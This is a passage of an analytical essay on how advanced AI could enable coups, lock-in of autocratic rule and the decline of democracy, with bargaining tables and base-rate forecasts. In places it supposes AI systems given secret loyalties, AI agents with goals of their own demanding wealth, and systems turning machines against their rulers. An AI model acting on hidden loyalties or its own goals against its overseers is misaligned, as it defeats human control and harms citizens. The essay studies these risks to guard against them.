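One of their reasons is that new technology may put terrible weapons within ordinary people's reach, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored in his vulnerable world hypothesis. Leaders would then have more to fear, but in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, an occasional threat of revolt is more likely to lead to democracy than a constant one. Widespread access to such weapons would also be a powerful argument for mass surveillance, as Bostrom recognised.

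They also suggest that AI agents might have goals of their own and demand a share of the wealth. That could weaken a ruler, but the ruler could also make a deal with the agents that left people out. Finally, they argue that democracy becomes more valuable as war becomes more destructive, because it helps states commit to peace. This gives citizens a reason to want democracy but doesn't give an autocrat a reason to grant it.

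In the earlier bargaining example, an elite with an income of 100 a year would lose 30 under democracy, 40 if it used repression and everything in a revolt. The table changes one or two numbers at a time to show how much the outcome depends on them. It assumes that people will not accept a promise instead of the vote.

| Situation | Elite keeps under democracy | Elite keeps by repression | What it does |
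|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70 | 60 | Shares power |
| Repression costs only 10 | 70 | 90 | Represses |
| Income rises to 1,000, voters still take 30 | 970 | 960 | Shares power |
| Income rises to 1,000, voters take 30% | 700 | 960 | Represses |
| Income rises to 1,000, voters take 30%, repression destroys 40% | 700 | 600 | Shares power |
| Revolt cannot succeed | 70 | 100, since it has nothing to repress | Offers nothing |

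Repression does not have to become free. In the original example, the elite changes its mind as soon as the cost falls below 30.

Even if AI makes the elite much richer, they may lose more by sharing power than by repression, because democracy lets voters choose how much to redistribute and voters may want a share of the new wealth. At a tax rate of 30%, an elite with 1,000 would lose 300 by sharing power and only 40 by repression. Some people argue that AI will create so much wealth that the rich will hardly notice sharing it, and this is true in the third row, where the elite pays only 30. Greater wealth would also not lead to repression in the fifth row, where crushing a revolt destroys a fixed share of the economy, so the elite's losses from repression grow as the economy does. But that case assumes the economy still depends on willing workers, and AI might remove that dependence.

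These figures are for an elite that already rules alone. In a democracy, the elite would first have to seize power, at an additional cost. With an income of 1,000 and taxes at 30%, repression would save it a net 260 a year, so a takeover that cost 500 would pay for itself within two years. At the original income of 100, the elite would never recover the cost of a takeover, because repression costs more than the taxes.

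AI might also weaken rulers' reason to democratise by making promises easier to keep. Goldstein and Salib expect it to help parties monitor agreements and commit to them. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' version of the theory, rulers who could sign an enforceable contract would never democratise, because they could guarantee everyone an income and keep all the power. Von Knebel thinks autocracies that provided for their citizens in this way, as the Gulf states do, might be the most stable of all because people would support them.

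### Proposals to preserve pluralism

Giving many people access to powerful AI would help citizens understand what their government was doing and organise against abuses. Goldstein and Salib note that the philosopher William MacAskill has proposed giving people superintelligent AI advisers for this purpose. But good advice would not protect anyone from armed drones, and a citizen with one copy of a model could not match a government running millions of copies. Giving everyone access would also give it to criminals and terrorists. A safer start would be to give legislatures, courts and auditors models as good as those the executive uses, with enough computing power to check the executive's work.

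Having several independent AI suppliers makes it harder for any one company to dominate a country, but easier for a government to get round a company that refuses an improper request. If each supplier independently has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that the government finds no willing supplier is 50% with one supplier and about 6% with four. The Pentagon had four suppliers, and Hegseth used the others as a bargaining tool against Anthropic.

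A law that set the same limits for every supplier would largely solve this problem, since no company could win a contract by offering to break them. It would also answer the objection that companies should not make military policy, because elected legislators would set the limits. But a legislature that already does what the president wants is unlikely to pass such a law, or to insist that the president obey it.

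Forethought recommends designing AI systems to follow the law instead of one person's orders, as a defence against AI-enabled coups. A military system might refuse to help the president close parliament, for example, just as soldiers have a duty to disobey a plainly illegal order. This proposal most directly addresses the problem that when AI replaces people, they are no longer there to refuse orders, and it would work faster than a court. It would also be more robust than Anthropic's contract terms if the limits were trained into the model and the government could not remove them.

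The difficulty is deciding what the law requires. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, but Anthropic worried that the law permitted too much surveillance. Two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about the government's treatment of the company within a month of each other, though they were applying different statutes. An AI system should not settle disputes like that during a crisis. More realistically, it could refuse a short list of unmistakable abuses, such as arresting legislators to stop a vote or ignoring the result of an election. Armed forces would still need to be convinced that it would not refuse by mistake in battle, and outsiders would need a way to check that nobody had secretly changed its instructions.

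Shared ownership would address the economic side. If ordinary people already owned 30% of the income from AI, they would have less to gain from taxing the rich, and the rich would have less reason to fear their votes. Broad ownership could also make the government dependent on many people again, as Goldstein and Salib hope, but only if the owners could withhold something it needed. A share in a national fund provides income but no control over the machines, and a government that no longer faced elections could cancel it. Norwegians, for example, own an oil fund through their state and control it mainly by voting.

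## How far can historical frequencies be used to forecast AI outcomes?

Historical frequencies are a sensible place to start because nobody has yet seized a country with advanced AI, so there is little direct evidence of what would follow. Without them, a forecast rests mostly on a story about how it might happen, and detailed stories tend to sound more likely than they are. A forecaster who starts from a base rate has to explain what would be different this time and how much that would change the probability. For example, democracy followed 40% of successful coups against dictatorships after 1990, so anyone who puts the figure for an AI-enabled coup at 5% or 80% should be able to explain the difference.

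*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* used reference classes in this way to set starting probabilities for AI disasters, and its final estimates were all higher. Starting from reference classes and then adjusting is reasonable, but the starting probabilities are less reliable than they look.

### Which past cases count?

Suppose officers in a one-party state use military AI to overthrow the ruling party. This case would belong to three historical classes with different rates of democratization. Democracy followed about two-thirds of dominant-party breakdowns between 1990 and 2010, 40% of successful coups against dictatorships since 1990, and fewer than 20% of coerced breakdowns since 1946. A forecaster could use only past cases that fit all three descriptions, but so few would remain that the estimate would be very imprecise, as it was for the 19 successful coups.

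The rates have also changed over time. Democracy followed 14% of successful coups during the Cold War, and mass protest is now much less closely linked with democracy than it was in the 1990s. A forecaster therefore has to judge which period the future will resemble. Someone who thought the 14% and 40% rates equally likely to apply today would start at 27%. None of the four clearest coups against autocracies since 2020 brought democracy. That result is about four times as likely at the 14% rate as at the 40% rate, so the forecast should fall to about 19%.

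But three of the four took place in neighbouring countries, and if those three count as one piece of evidence, the forecast falls only to about 23%. The same problem affects the larger data sets, because many transitions came in waves. With 50 independent cases and a rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. If the cases came in ten waves of five, and outcomes within a wave had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide only as much information as 17 independent cases, and the margin would be about 24 points. AI could cause another wave by reaching many countries at once, so future outcomes may be linked too.

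Most past breakdowns happened in fairly poor autocracies, whereas most countries leading in AI are rich democracies. No democracy as rich as the United States has broken down, so there is no record of how often such democracies recover.

Nearly all the cases were also single countries that foreign governments could influence. Nobody has the leverage over the United States or China that donors had over Niger's junta in 1999, and those two countries might instead influence others. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's research into AI-enabled coups, expects a democratic America to share some of the benefits of its AI, because its companies would compete to sell it abroad and many powerful Americans value trade and democratic allies. He says a dictator could order the companies to charge foreigners as much as possible and use the country's lead to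 dominate others. A seizure of power in the leading country could therefore reduce the chance of pluralism elsewhere, an effect that a count of separate national cases would not include.

### Fewer second chances

The median autocratic regime in the Geddes data lasted 14 years, which corresponds to about a 5% risk of falling each year. Countries that missed one opportunity for democracy therefore often got another. If 26% of breakdowns lead to lasting democracy, as in the earlier calculation, a country that has four independent breakdowns has about a 70% chance of reaching it at least once. If AI made the regime that followed the first breakdown impossible to remove, the chance would stay at 26%.

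*Stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare's 2024 profile for 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to foreign enemies, resistance at home and the problem of succession. AI might weaken all three. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes how a government with no serious rivals could make its rules permanent. It would train an AI system to understand and enforce a constitution, then make military and police machines obey that system. It would store copies in several places in case one was destroyed. As later systems learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that their goals had not changed. A ruler's death would matter much less, because the system would carry on. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the same argument at greater length in *AGI and Lock-in*.

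A ruler would not need such complete control from the start. MacAskill suggests that a government secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". At a constant yearly risk of 5%, fewer than one regime in 100 would last a century. If the risk started at 5% but halved every decade, about 36% would last a century, and almost none of those would ever fall.

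This is the most important reason to doubt that historical rates will carry over, but it concerns technology that does not exist. Engineers would have to keep an AI system's goals fixed for decades while the world changed, and hackers or the system itself might turn the machines against the ruler. AI could also enforce a liberal constitution, with elections and limits on power. If the first outcome were permanent, it would matter more, whether it was good or bad.

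### Democracy in a thousand years

In 2021 the researcher Ben Garfinkel estimated a roughly four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a much smaller share of people will live under democracy than today. He started from the roughly 5,000-year history of states, in which democracy has been common for only about the last 200 years. He also thought that industrialisation had created unusually good conditions for democracy, and that automation would end them by making human labour nearly worthless.

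One critic replied that a trend that has lasted two centuries is itself evidence that it will continue. Some trends of that length have ended, as witch-hunting did in early modern Europe, but the spread of Christianity and Islam has lasted far longer. The critic suggested staying closer to 50% until someone had counted how often such trends last. Garfinkel agreed that a count would be useful.

A rule of thumb from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gives a rough idea of how much two centuries should count for. If we are seeing a trend at a random point in its life, and it has lasted T years so far, the chance that it will last at least another t years is

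T / (T + t).

Under this rule, a 200-year trend has an 80% chance of lasting another 50 years but only a 17% chance of lasting another 1,000. The record so far is therefore reassuring about the next few decades, but over a millennium it supports a figure close to Garfinkel's. However, the rule uses no knowledge of democracy, and democracy could decline and then return.

Another reply was that democratic institutions tend to persist. Once democracy is established, people come to expect it, economic and political power shifts, and the army's role changes, so democracy might outlive the conditions that produced it. Garfinkel doubted that it could do so for centuries, partly because many of the conditions that help democracy emerge also help it survive. The research on wealth gives the critics some support, since wealth seems to help democracies survive more than it helps create them. However,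 that research is based on countries whose economies still relied on human labor.

### Forecasts about AI and democracy

More recent forecasts concern the next few years or decades. Davidson told AXRP that he would put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, which he called "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will build superintelligent AI, and that their chief executives will face few effective checks and will want more influence. He is less sure that anyone will do something as extreme as giving the systems a secret loyalty, or that it would work. An army would use hundreds of different AI systems, built by several contractors and checked by people worried about foreign spies, so it might be very hard to give them all the same secret loyalty.

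Davidson treated these doubts roughly as two steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16%. He regarded that as in the same range as 10%. He said the true figure might be higher, because a company's leaders and a head of state could each attempt a coup. A 20% chance for each step would give 4%, and a 60% chance would give 36%. He thinks the risk is greater in countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders already hold much of the power they would need.

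Clare's estimate in *Stable totalitarianism* is much lower because it concerns a more extreme outcome. He gives a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible within about a century, a 25% chance that someone will then attempt it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplied together, these give about 0.3%. *David Althaus's Shortform* quotes Clare's estimate as 1 in 30,000, which is about 90 times lower, so the inputs or the definition may have changed. Althaus puts the chance that a totalitarian regime will control a significant part of humanity's future considerably higher. The economist Bryan Caplan has given a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

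The best recent survey of many forecasters is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June, the Institute asked AI experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be rated authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index by 2040. China and Russia already are, and the median expert expected little change overall. But if AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

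If the eight countries had equal and independent risks, each would need about a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian to produce the 25% figure. This is about 0.9% a year, higher than any of Treisman's estimates for the United States. The same risk would imply a 6% chance that three or more became authoritarian, close to the experts' 5%. The experts therefore do not seem to expect one shock to end many democracies at once, although medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other. The survey may also understate the danger to pluralism, because a country can stop being a democracy on this index without becoming "authoritarian".

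Forecasting websites cover American democracy over a shorter period, without asking specifically about AI. Metaculus users, who don't stake money on their predictions, put the chance that The Economist would stop classing the United States as a democracy before 2030 at 17% in March 2026, down from 25% the previous October. The newer figure comes from *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), which argues that such forecasts deserve less trust than political scientists' ratings. Traders have little reason to correct a wrong price if profiting from it means tying up their money for years.

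That problem affects markets that use money, but not Metaculus. It also tends to make unlikely events look too likely, so it is weak evidence that markets underestimate a collapse. The article compares forecasts from October 2025 to March 2026 with a fall in experts' ratings between November 2024 and April 2025, so the forecasters may already have reacted to that fall. Its data are also doubtful. It reports a price of 26% on 8 October 2025 for a market on whether Donald Trump's second term would be "the end of democracy as we know it", while *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US* (2025) reports 48% for the same day.

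Even so, a 17% risk by 2030 is almost 5% a year, about eight times Treisman's highest estimate for the United States. Much of that gap is probably due to the country's recent decline, which began after his data end.

### After a seizure of power in a rich democracy

The two calculations below combine historical rates with explicit guesses about AI. They are only illustrations and do not come from any of the studies. Each starts after the old order has fallen and estimates the chance that democracy follows and then lasts ten years.

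If a small group used AI to seize power in a rich democracy, the closest historical comparison with enough cases would be breakdowns of democracy since 1994. Democracy returned after 54% of them, according to V-Dem. If 66% of the restored democracies lasted ten years, the historical chance of a lasting recovery would be about 36%.

AI would probably make democracy less likely to return, because the new rulers would depend less on other people. But the country's citizens would be used to elections, its parties and regional governments would have experience of holding power, and rivals might have AI nearly as good. As a best guess, the chance that democracy returns would be 40% of its historical level. The chance of a lasting recovery would then be 54% × 40% × 66%, or about 14%.

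The last column of this table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their best guesses.

| Assumption | Best guess | Plausible range | Chance of lasting democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical chance that democracy returns | 54% | 45–70% | 12–18% |
| Share of that chance left after AI's effects | 40% | 10–90% | 4–32% |
| Chance that the restored democracy lasts ten years | 66% | 50–75% | 11–16% |

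The estimate ranges from 2% with every assumption at its least hopeful to 47% with every assumption at its most hopeful. The assumption about how AI affects the chance of recovery matters most. The 10% figure would fit rulers whose machines were reliable and whose opponents had nothing comparable, while the 90% figure would fit rulers who still needed officers, engineers and tax officials to obey them.

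The chance that anyone seizes power is even less certain. If it is 10%, as Davidson estimates, the overall chance that the United States suffers an AI-enabled coup without a lasting recovery would be about 9%. If it is 1%, the overall chance would be about 0.9%.

### After the breakdown of a dominant-party autocracy

If AI wrecks the economy of a one-party state and the party loses control, 50% seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that democracy follows, provided that foreign support for democracy is weaker than it was in the 1990s but stronger than during the Cold War. This estimate lies between the two-thirds recorded for dominant-party breakdowns from 1990 to 2010 and the lower rate for the whole period since 1946.

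The adjustment for AI can be smaller here, because the party has already fallen despite whatever AI it had. Its successors might still inherit its surveillance system, and neighbouring democracies might be too busy with their own economic troubles to help. If AI cuts the historical chance of democracy by a fifth, and 66% of new democracies last ten years, the chance of lasting democracy is about 26%.

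| Assumption | Best guess | Plausible range | Chance of lasting democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical chance that democracy follows | 50% | 20–75% | 11–40% |
| Share of that chance left after AI's effects | 80% | 50–100% | 17–33% |
| Chance that the new democracy lasts ten years | 66% | 50–75% | 20–30% |

The full range is 5% to 56%, and where a case falls within it depends most on how the party leaves power. The 20% figure is the approximate rate for all coerced breakdowns, and the 75% figure is the approximate rate for all uncoerced ones. The low end therefore fits a party that falls to a coup or an uprising, and the high end fits one that loses an election or negotiates its exit.

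The party might also stay in power. If its yearly risk of breaking down were 5%, it would have a 40% chance of doing so within ten years. If better surveillance halved the yearly risk, that chance would drop to about 22%, even if the economic shock made the country much harder to govern.

The second forecast is also sensitive to who controls the military and surveillance technology when the party falls. If a united army or security service took over a working drone force and a nationwide surveillance system, AI might cut the chance of lasting democracy to a tenth of its historical level, as in the worst case for a rich democracy. The chance would then be about 3%, and AI would matter more than how the party left power.
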